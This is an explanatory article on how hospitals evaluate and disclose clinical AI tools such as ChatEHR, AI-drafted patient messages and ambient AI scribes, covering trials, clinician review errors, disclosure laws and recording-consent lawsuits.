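Griot and colleagues think the pilot's higher rate came from enthusiastic volunteers who knew they were being studied. They suggest that clinicians give no feedback because rating an answer takes time away from patient care, the software lets them continue without doing it, and an answer that is merely good enough gives them no reason to click. Explaining a rating takes further clicks. Of the 18 ratings with a written comment in the pilot, 13 were negative.

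Users in the Louvain pilot reported one hallucination among 815 answers, whereas Stanford's automated check estimated an average of 0.73 per summary. The two hospitals used different models, and not all of the Louvain answers were summaries, but much of the difference probably arises because Louvain relied on users to report errors while Stanford searched for them. Omissions were the most common reason Louvain's clinicians gave for negative ratings, and Stanford's check does not count them.

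Griot and colleagues doubt that a hospital can supervise such a system through voluntary ratings, and suggest reviewing a random sample of conversations instead. Even a small sample would help. If clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen answers and rejected 39%, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 400) = 0.048

or about five percentage points either way. That is far more informative than 1,196 ratings from people who chose to give them. At five minutes per answer, the review would take about 33 hours. The reviewers would need access to the patients' records, and they would still be judging the answers without knowing what happened to the patients.

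### Why a rating is not an outcome

An answer that a clinician liked benefits the patient only if it is correct, it changes what the clinician does, and that change improves the patient's health. Ratings may not reflect whether an answer is correct. One Louvain physician marked down an answer for mentioning palliative care, which was not in the notes, but admitted that the team was considering it. Another rated an answer positively but commented that it had misdescribed an operation on the patient's eye muscles.

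In a third case, the assistant suggested tuberculosis as a cause of a patient's low oxygen, a possibility the doctors had not considered. They rated the suggestion positively and planned to rule the disease out. The rating would be the same whether the patient had tuberculosis, making the suggestion potentially very valuable, or did not have it and was tested unnecessarily.

Stanford does track some of what happens next. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as possible hospice candidates, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care. For the chat window, the benefit is estimated as time saved. Shah and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that each question saves ten minutes, then multiply by about 300 questions a day and a doctor's hourly pay to get $2.2 million a year. They leave out the benefit to patients and give an example of why it is hard to count. ChatEHR found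 an outside diagnosis in the record of a patient whose tumour pathologists had been unable to classify, and this led them to a definite answer.

IHI, a US health care quality organisation, points out that linking a model's use to changes in deaths or readmissions takes time, combined data and expert analysts, and that most health systems lack the staff or money to do it thoroughly. Louvain decided not to measure outcomes because that would have required a controlled study. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), this is a general problem with deployed AI. Running a system produces plenty of data, but that data supports claims about quality only under certain conditions.

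### The same tool as a rollout and as a trial

Stanford's review board ruled that the study by Unell and colleagues was not human subjects research. Louvain's ethics committee classed its project as a "practice study", so the hospital could use the assistant on live records without a trial protocol. Suppose Stanford had instead given ChatEHR to a randomly chosen half of its doctors and compared readmissions between the two groups' patients, to learn whether such tools improve care. That trial would meet the Common Rule's definition of research, so a board would have to review it, and patients would have to consent unless the board waived the requirement. Yet it would expose half as many patients to summaries with the same errors, and the hospital would learn much more.

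The ruling on Unell and colleagues' study is easier to defend than this comparison suggests. The researchers analysed existing questions and ratings, and their predictor did not change any answers. ChatEHR would have been running whether or not they studied it. Stanford also scrutinised the rollout. Since 2023 it has had its own approval process for AI, which can include an ethics assessment of who benefits, who bears the burdens and whether to notify patients. Its executives reviewed the pilot's results before approving the launch. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the hospital monitors AI systems after launch. But those executives also expect the software to save money, which the hospital estimates at $6 million in the first year, whereas a US review board must include at least one member from outside the institution.

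The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer has long argued that this difference in treatment is a mistake. In 2015 she gave the name "A/B illusion" to the tendency to see an experiment comparing two practices as more suspect than imposing either one on everyone without evidence. In her view, heavy rules for trials can leave patients worse off, because an organisation can avoid the rules by not finding out whether its practice works. The research ethicists Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and Tom Beauchamp have argued for simpler consent, and sometimes none, when a randomized study compares accepted treatments and adds little risk or burden.

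One objection is that consent also respects a patient's right to refuse, however small the risk. Another is that someone has to decide which trials are low-risk, and it is unclear whether a ChatEHR trial would qualify while nobody knows how harmful its errors are. ChatEHR is also not an accepted treatment. US boards can already waive consent for some studies, so part of what the reformers want may require only a board willing to do so.

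Others would keep the rules for trials and tighten those for rollouts. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. They want hospitals to test formally for changes in the incoming data and, separately, for falls in performance, using as few expert-checked cases as possible. ChatEHR could meet that standard with a random sample of its answers, but not with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

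*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) goes further. It suggests a short licence for a system that keeps changing and that the hospital cannot monitor. When the licence expires, the system must pass its tests again. It also recommends a plan for withdrawing a system that fails or whose supplier goes out of business. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* agrees that review before launch cannot catch problems that emerge only in use, but warns that badly designed rules would delay useful products. It proposes cheap surveillance aimed at the systems that need it. The main difficulty with all these proposals is cost. Stanford has data scientists in its IT department, but a small hospital might have to choose between breaking the rules and going without the tool.

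A third position rejects the sharp line between research and care. In 2013 Faden, Kass, Beauchamp and colleagues proposed an ethics for "learning" health systems, which would continuously study their own routine care. Hospitals and clinicians would have a duty to learn from their work, and patients would have some duty to contribute. Oversight would depend on an activity's risks and burdens rather than on whether it is called research or care. The duty on patients is the most disputed part, because people who are ill did not choose to become a source of evidence.

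Shah and colleagues describe ChatEHR in similar terms, as a "learning ecosystem" that improves through feedback between clinicians, models and systems. That description leaves out patients, and the improvement depends on feedback that clinicians seldom give. They also worry that users who come to trust the tool will stop checking it, and suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. If clinicians checked less, they would notice fewer errors and might rate the tool more highly as a result.

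A hospital could learn more by randomizing the order in which departments receive a new tool and comparing patient records between departments that have it and those still waiting. Everyone would get the tool eventually, and an ethics board could decide in advance whether patients needed to consent or only to be told. Penda's first study used much the same design, with its ethics committee's agreement. Stanford opened ChatEHR to all 7,000 eligible clinicians on the same day, so it can now compare users only with colleagues who chose not to use it.

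## AI-drafted messages and whether patients are told

ChatEHR's output is for clinicians, but many hospitals also use language models to draft messages to patients. A clinician is supposed to check each draft before sending it. Hospitals disagree about whether to tell patients that software wrote the first version. An early public dispute over this question began at Koko, a free online mental health service.

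### What Koko told its users

Koko's users post about a problem and receive replies from other users, who are not therapists. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that in October 2022 the company let these helpers request drafts from a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The helpers could edit, send or reject each draft. In the few days before Koko ended it, the test produced 30,000 messages and reached about 4,000 people.

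Koko co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved. But he added that it "didn't work" once people found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them.

Morris denied this. He told Vice, in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot" and that new users learned about the bot when they joined. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quotes him calling the feature "opt-in", but the helpers seem to have been the ones who made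 that choice. The people asking for support could decide only whether to read the reply, which came with the note attached.

If Morris's account is right, the claim that caused the protest was based on an impression rather than a result. The high ratings came from people whose messages carried the note, while the staff who found the replies "sterile" had read a great many of them. The ratings also could not show whether anyone's mental health improved.

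### Whether research rules applied

Morris told Vice that a university could have run the same test as "exempt" research, because it added no risk, deceived nobody and collected no personal information. Gizmodo reports that Koko neither needed nor received approval from a review board. These claims differ because an exempt study falls under the Common Rule but is excused from some of its requirements, whereas the rule generally does not cover a private company's own project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rule governs research that federal agencies support.

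If the rule had applied, the lack of personal information would not by itself have excluded Koko's experiment. A person counts as a human subject if a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, even without learning their name. Changing the replies people receive and collecting their ratings fits that description. One exemption covers harmless behavioural experiments, but only with adults who agree in advance. According to New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), most people who have used Koko's services are adolescents.

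The ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, said that people with mental health problems need clear consent, an independent review and a warning that the tool is experimental. A note on each message falls well short of this, because it arrives after the person has asked for help and does not mention any risk or offer a reply without AI. After the protest, Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics review for future experiments.

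### Drafts in the hospital inbox

Patients write to clinicians through a portal, a secure website linked to the electronic health record (EHR). The software shows the clinician an AI-drafted reply beside the message, and the clinician edits it or writes a new one. UC San Diego Health was among the first to build this into its EHR, according to *AI Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. Hospitals hoped the drafts would reduce the time clinicians spend on messages, which contributes to burnout.

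*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, most of which used simulated messages. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used AI drafts for about 20% of replies. They reported less exhaustion but spent as much time reading and writing as before. At another health system, where use was 17.5% at first, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

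The San Diego study provides the strongest evidence on whether drafts save time because, of the 23 studies, it is the only one Hu and colleagues class as a randomized trial. Some physicians got the drafts immediately and others had to wait. Those with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. The later study of 100 physicians also found no significant time savings.

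Other studies found small time savings. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 mini review, describes a longer pilot in which AI drafts made responses 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds, while clinicians, the most expensive staff, saved only three.

In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals for ten months. They used a draft for 19.4% of their replies. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median of 331 seconds for replies that started from a draft and 355 seconds for other replies. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they used drafts for may have been easier to answer.

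The New York software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered. For every 100 messages, clinicians would answer 20 and use a draft for about four (19.4%) of those answers. If each draft they use saves 24 seconds, they save roughly 93 seconds in total. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for even one second would take longer than that.

Better drafts would help, but imitating a doctor's style well is not enough. Dartmouth researchers compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. They concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but they have not yet timed doctors editing drafts.

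### Four planted errors

A clinician saves time only by doing less work on the reply, and some of that work is what catches mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check drafts by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 invented patient messages with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained a serious error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

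- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no mention that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

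These figures also show that editing is unreliable evidence of checking. For each faulty draft, at most nine doctors sent it unedited but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the text without correcting the mistake. A hospital that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would have wrongly included these.

### Why human review is a weak safeguard

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestion too readily, is the most likely explanation for many of these misses. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to ask what could be wrong with a vomiting child. When given a fluent draft about stomach viruses, the doctor is more likely to ask whether it reads well. The draft reads well and contains nothing false, but it omits the advice to seek urgent care, which the doctor can notice only by thinking through the case again.

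Reviewers miss more errors when software is reliable, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find. The share of drafts that reach patients with an error is e × m, where e is the share of drafts that contain one and m is the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a new model cuts e from 4% to 1%, but doctors check less carefully and m rises from 50% to 90%. The share of messages with an error falls from 2% to 0.9%. Patients are still better off, but a hospital that assumed doctors were as careful as before would expect 0.5%.

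Biro and colleagues' simulation may overstate how well doctors catch errors, since 22% of the drafts had a serious one. Doctors who see a serious error in only one of several hundred drafts have less reason to stay alert. On the other hand, the patients were invented, so the participants may have taken less care than they would at work. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, and a doctor who did not know the current vaccine advice could not have corrected the draft even by reading it carefully.

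*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Doctors had a lower workload when they told the model what to change than when they edited the text themselves, but they introduced errors and their answers were less precise.

No ethics committee would let researchers send real patients messages with planted errors, so the evidence comes from a simulation. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends testing message tools on a separate platform before connecting them to live records. Once a tool is in use, a hospital could add fictitious patients to clinicians' inboxes and record who catches the errors planted in the drafts, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. It could also require clinicians to record their own assessment of a serious symptom before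 they see the draft. That would reduce automation bias but take up most of the time the draft was supposed to save.

### How patients reacted to the label

In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of telling patients that AI had drafted a message. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023. Each person received up to three invented exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan.

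The researchers varied the author and the label separately. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply, and the label named a human, named AI or was omitted. Some people therefore read a physician's reply labelled as AI, or a GPT-3.5 reply labelled as human. Three topics, two authors and three labels made 18 versions.

| | Satisfied with the exchange |
|---|---|
| **Who wrote the reply** | |
| AI | 85.0% |
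| Physician | 75.6% |
| **What the label said** | |
| AI | 78.0% |
| Human | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |

On a five-point scale, AI-written replies scored 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for people felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not detectably depend on who had written the reply or how serious the topic was, so the effects of authorship and labelling can be added. If both were labelled honestly, an AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a physician's reply (0.30 − 0.13).

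These figures give hospitals little reason to fear that disclosure will make patients unhappy, although the participants were reading about someone else's possible cancer and were older and better educated than the committee members who did not respond. Two physicians had also checked the AI replies for accuracy, so the survey cannot show how patients react to inaccurate ones. Patients may be satisfied even with a dangerous message, as the reply about stomach viruses would probably have pleased a worried parent.

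In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI. The wording that most often came first, with 33%, said that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Cavalier and colleagues say that Duke is adopting it. This wording is short and reassuring, but it doesn't mention AI, and it misstates who wrote the message if the software wrote it and Dr. T. approved it.

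### The case for telling patients and the case against

Most Americans want providers to disclose their use of AI, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*. Few know when it happens. In the same Pew Research Center survey, which Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, sets beside a survey of doctors, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care and 46% did not know. Among physicians, 81% reported using AI in their practice, though this includes 9% who were unsure which uses applied to them. Hospital leaders have not settled the question either. In September 2026 the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham debated it with the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a US government research agency, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*

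Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure even if it makes patients somewhat less satisfied. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that hiding the source of a message adds to the power clinicians already have over them. Patients cannot easily identify the source themselves. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 392 members of the public correctly identified the author of a reply only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

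Telling patients that software drafted a message may also make them safer. If doctors miss two-thirds of the serious errors in drafts, the patient is the last person who can catch the errors they miss. A patient who knows that software wrote the draft may be quicker to call the clinic when the advice does not fit their symptoms. Nobody has shown that disclosure has this effect, and it could also lead patients to ignore correct advice.

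Opponents of disclosure can argue that the doctor who sends a message is responsible for all of it, whether it began as an AI draft, a nurse's note or a standard template. Hospitals do not tell patients when a message is based on a template. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, supports transparency in principle but doubts that a bare notice means much to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. A notice also gives patients no choice unless they can ask for a reply without AI.

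Comparing AI drafts with templates is fair for a refill request but weaker for a new symptom, because an AI draft then contains a judgement about the patient that a template does not. Much also depends on whether the doctor really reviews the draft. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients' comfort with AI in clinical decisions depended on human oversight. A hospital that relies on that oversight to justify not telling patients about AI drafts should be able to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

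### Does telling patients spoil the evidence?

Researchers have a further reason to hesitate over labelling, because a label can change the behaviour they want to measure. If a hospital compared labelled AI-drafted replies with unlabelled replies from doctors, the result would mix the effect of the text with the effect of the label. In the Duke survey, the AI-drafted text alone added 0.30 points, but this comparison would have shown a gain of about 0.21. The label might also change how many follow-up questions patients ask.

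This does not justify leaving patients uninformed, because a hospital can tell everyone in advance that AI may have drafted some replies, without marking which ones, and explain afterwards. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult similarly told every patient about the tool but not which group their clinician was in. Such a notice may still affect how people behave, but it affects both groups equally.

If the hospital plans to label messages in routine use, it should test them with the label. The 0.21 figure would then be the useful one because it describes what patients will receive.

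### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

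That exemption covers most drafted portal replies, because clinicians are supposed to check them all. It gives hospitals a good reason to keep a person involved, and it spares patients a warning on text that a doctor has effectively rewritten. But the law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A doctor in California who read the reply about stomach viruses, missed the ketoacidosis and sent it could rely on the exemption, and the parent would not be told that AI had drafted it.

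Texas has since passed two broader laws. One, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. The other, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in connection with treatment no later than the day treatment begins, except in emergencies. It does not exempt reviewed text, but the required notice, that people are interacting with an AI system, is an awkward fit for a message from their own doctor. Illinois restricted AI in therapy in 2025 but exempted peer support, so a test like Koko's would probably fall outside that law too.

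*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, would instead require disclosure whenever AI moves beyond being a background tool and takes a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Patients would not gain a veto or a right to care without AI. The note's main example is radiology. Applied to portal messages, its rule would cover advice about a swollen leg but not a refill reminder, even if a doctor had approved both. Hospitals would find this rule harder to apply than California's, because someone has to decide which messages involve clinical judgement, and the parent who wrote about a vomiting child may have thought the question was routine.

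## AI scribes and consent to being recorded

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. As with drafted messages, a clinician is supposed to check the text, but using a scribe also means recording a private conversation. Researchers have found scribes much easier to test in randomized trials than diagnostic software. They have learned a good deal about how scribes affect clinicians' time and exhaustion, but far less about whether errors in the notes harm patients. Patients in several US states have sued over recordings they say they never agreed to.

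### From conversation to signed note

A visit with a scribe usually has four steps:

1. The clinician asks for permission and starts an app on a phone. Abridge, a large supplier, advises placing the phone between doctor and patient, according to Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*
2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a note. At Stanford, as *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes, the draft arrives within minutes in four parts: the history of the illness, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan.
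4. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it.

Older dictation software typed what the doctor said. An AI scribe also selects what to include, so its draft can read well but leave out something the patient mentioned.

In the 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues, 73% of US hospitals had such software. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of hospitals with Epic's records software had adopted a scribe by June 2025. Hospitals with Epic's software made up 42.4% of more than 6,500 hospitals. Use within hospitals is growing too. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*, reports that adoption at Stanford reached 48% when executives had expected 30%, and that clinicians there have used scribes in more than a million visits.

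### Two scribes at UCLA

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The researchers measured writing time from software logs and surveyed the physicians about how they felt.

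| Compared with no scribe | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Writing time per note | −1.7% (within chance) | −9.5% |
| Burnout and work-life score (10–50, higher is better) | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Task load (0–400) | −40 | −32 (just within chance) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 | −0.23 (just within chance) |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. But physicians in the control group, who had no scribe, also got faster, by 18 seconds. A before-and-after study without a control group would have put the software's effect at 41 seconds instead of 23.

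A saving of 23 seconds per note comes to less than eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. But physicians used Nabla in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those, it was about 78 seconds per visit (23 ÷ 0.295).

In a trial where physicians used AI scribes in roughly 15,000 visits, they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild adverse event. The accuracy ratings came from a survey, so they reflect only errors that physicians noticed.

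### A staggered start in Wisconsin

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the AI scribe Abridge with 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The clinicians were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, so all of them eventually got it. This stepped-wedge design compares clinicians who have the tool with those still waiting, and each clinician's work with the tool with their own earlier work.

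It also needs few participants. The planners wanted to detect a change of 0.44 standard deviations in well-being, with an 85% chance of success and a stricter threshold than usual because they had two main outcomes. An ordinary two-group trial that measured each clinician once would need

n = 2 × (2.24 + 1.04)² ÷ 0.44² ≈ 111

clinicians per group, or 222 in all. Measuring the same people repeatedly, with and without the tool, let the team manage with 66.

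Burnout fell by 20%. Professional fulfilment rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. The summary of Afshar and Baumann's talk gives savings of 21 minutes in writing notes and 30 minutes in work outside working hours. According to their slides, however, converting the logs to a standard eight-hour day had created some extreme values. When the team removed the top 3% of observations, the saving outside working hours shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in note-writing time held up in a similar check.

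The Wisconsin team examined the notes more closely than UCLA did. A sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, on scales that appear to run to 5. The team's toolkit includes a language model for grading notes, so these scores may share the weaknesses of other model graders. The averages also don't show how many notes contained dangerous fabrications. In another sample, diagnoses in AI-drafted notes matched the final billing codes better than diagnoses in clinician-written notes did (6.87 against 5.94 out of 10). A closer match helps a hospital get paid, but it doesn't establish that the note is right about the patient.

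Small changes around an AI scribe can matter as much as the software itself. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that before the trial began, a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35%. The team fixed this by redesigning the template and retraining users. Abridge, which makes the scribe, could also update it without telling the hospital, so the team watched for sudden shifts in time spent writing notes, work outside hours and use of the tool. But an update could make the scribe leave out drug allergies without changing any of these measures.

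### Five health systems, without random assignment

The largest evaluation, published in *JAMA* in 2026, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 at the same five institutions who did not. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day, or 10%, on documentation and saw one extra patient every two weeks. Time in the record system outside working hours did not differ significantly.

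Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. The other 68% might not save as much by using it more, since they may have chosen not to use it in the visits where it helped least.

Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, points out that savings this small probably do not explain the whole fall in burnout. Clinicians may benefit more from being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard. They may also have expected the tool to help and answered the surveys accordingly, since they always know whether a scribe is writing their notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which most clinicians said they saved hours a week. But the logs showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day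 week. Burnout did not change significantly.

Uncontrolled studies report better results. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no comparison group, the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, considers the UCLA and Wisconsin trials the best evidence available but rates the certainty as limited. It estimates that the effect on burnout in a new setting could range from a reduction to an increase.

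### Why these trials were possible

The main subjects in a scribe trial are clinicians, who are easy to find and usually want the tool. Each writes dozens of notes a week, and the record system logs how long each one takes, so researchers can measure an effect within two months. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, by contrast, researchers had to phone thousands of patients to count about 200 treatment failures, and still could not tell whether the tool helped.

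Ethical approval is also easier when the direct risk to patients seems low. With an AI scribe, the doctor has heard the conversation and has to sign the note. UCLA's registry entry, reproduced on Syfrah, states that "this initiative is not being done for research purposes", although the team planned to publish the results. UCLA Health says its institutional review board approved the protocol. Physicians had to get each patient's verbal consent to the recording, but the entry mentions no separate consent to taking part in a trial.

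The assumption of low risk is weakest for omissions, which a doctor with automation bias can easily miss. Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking her blood thinner, but the signed note still lists it. The mistake might have no effect until six months later, when a surgeon reads the note or a tool such as ChatEHR repeats it in a summary. UCLA's two-month trial could not have detected this, and its main outcome used no information about individual patients.

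The studies below will fill only part of this gap. UCLA is surveying patients of the physicians in its trial about what they thought of their doctor. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* calls the effect on patient-oriented outcomes a "critical evidence gap". In Wisconsin, patients said in interviews that their doctors were more attentive and their notes easier to read, but only 20 of the 856 people invited took part. England's National Health Service is also evaluating scribes, and *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned quasi-experiment, which compares groups without assigning them by chance.

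Someone has to compare the note with the recording to find errors that the doctor missed. That is impossible with Nabla, which stores no audio. Deleting the audio protects patients from leaks but destroys the best evidence of what they said. A hospital could ask a random sample of patients to let it keep their recordings for a few weeks, have clinicians check them against the signed notes, and then search later records to see whether other doctors had copied any errors.

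### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

In July 2025 Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. He later read in his medical notes that he had been told about a recording and had consented to it, but he says neither happened. In November he filed a proposed class action on behalf of all patients in the same position.

de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, sets out the allegations. Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025, and the app sent full recordings to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review them. The software inserted the statements about consent into patients' charts automatically. When Saucedo complained, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file could stay on the servers for about a month. The suit estimates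 that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and an order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. The suit gives no total but cites a California law that allows $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

Sharp has not publicly answered the allegations. It told Sisson that patient safety and privacy are its "top priorities" and that it could not comment on a pending case. The press had reported no ruling by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven.

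The alleged false statements matter for research as well as privacy. Notes from Stanford's scribe also have a section documenting that the clinician notified the patient and reviewed the draft. Such a section is useful if the clinician fills it in after asking, but if software adds it to every note, a hospital that audits its charts will find nearly perfect consent even where clinicians often forget to ask.

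### One-party and all-party consent

US federal law and most states allow a recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it. In these states, a doctor who records a visit without the patient's knowledge usually doesn't break the recording law, but may break hospital policy. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, require everyone to agree, so a clinician there must also ask a spouse or friend who has come along.

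Similar suits have followed the one against Sharp. TechTarget reports that in April 2026 patients sued two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court over their use of Abridge. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

Hospitals can argue that a scribe is only a tool for taking notes, like a dictation machine. Californian courts are split on the same argument about companies that record chats on other firms' websites. Some judges treat the recording company as an extension of the firm that hired it. Others treat it as an outsider listening in if it could use the recording for its own purposes. Under the second approach, a hospital's legal position depends partly on what its contract lets the scribe's supplier do with the audio.

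### What suppliers keep

The federal privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share identifiable records, without asking each patient, with a supplier that works for it. The supplier may use the records only as the contract and the law allow. If the contract permits, the supplier can remove the identifiers. HIPAA then no longer restricts what the supplier does with the data, including training a model. Audio is harder to de-identify than text because HIPAA counts a voice print as an identifier.

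Abridge said in 2020 that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from patients who had given informed consent. Sisson could not determine whether Abridge now also trains on recordings from the hospitals it serves, and the company did not respond to questions. Its website refers patients to their provider's privacy notice, and the notice on Sharp's website dated from April 2003.

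A lawsuit alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let Abridge take recordings of patient conversations offsite and use them to improve its products, according to Van Alstin in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Ohio law requires only one party to a conversation to consent to its being recorded.

Patients may have less access to the audio than the supplier does. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and held that the audio serves administrative purposes. A patient who thinks a note is wrong may therefore be unable to get the recording to check it.

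### How clinicians ask

Consent practices vary even within one city. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente's care teams are supposed to ask patients and anyone with them before using the tool. Abridge suggests that doctors describe "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask whether that is okay. Patients who hear only this description don't learn that the tool uses AI, that the recording goes to another company, or how long that company keeps it. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that hospitals should ask for consent to recording separately from other paperwork and let patients withdraw it.

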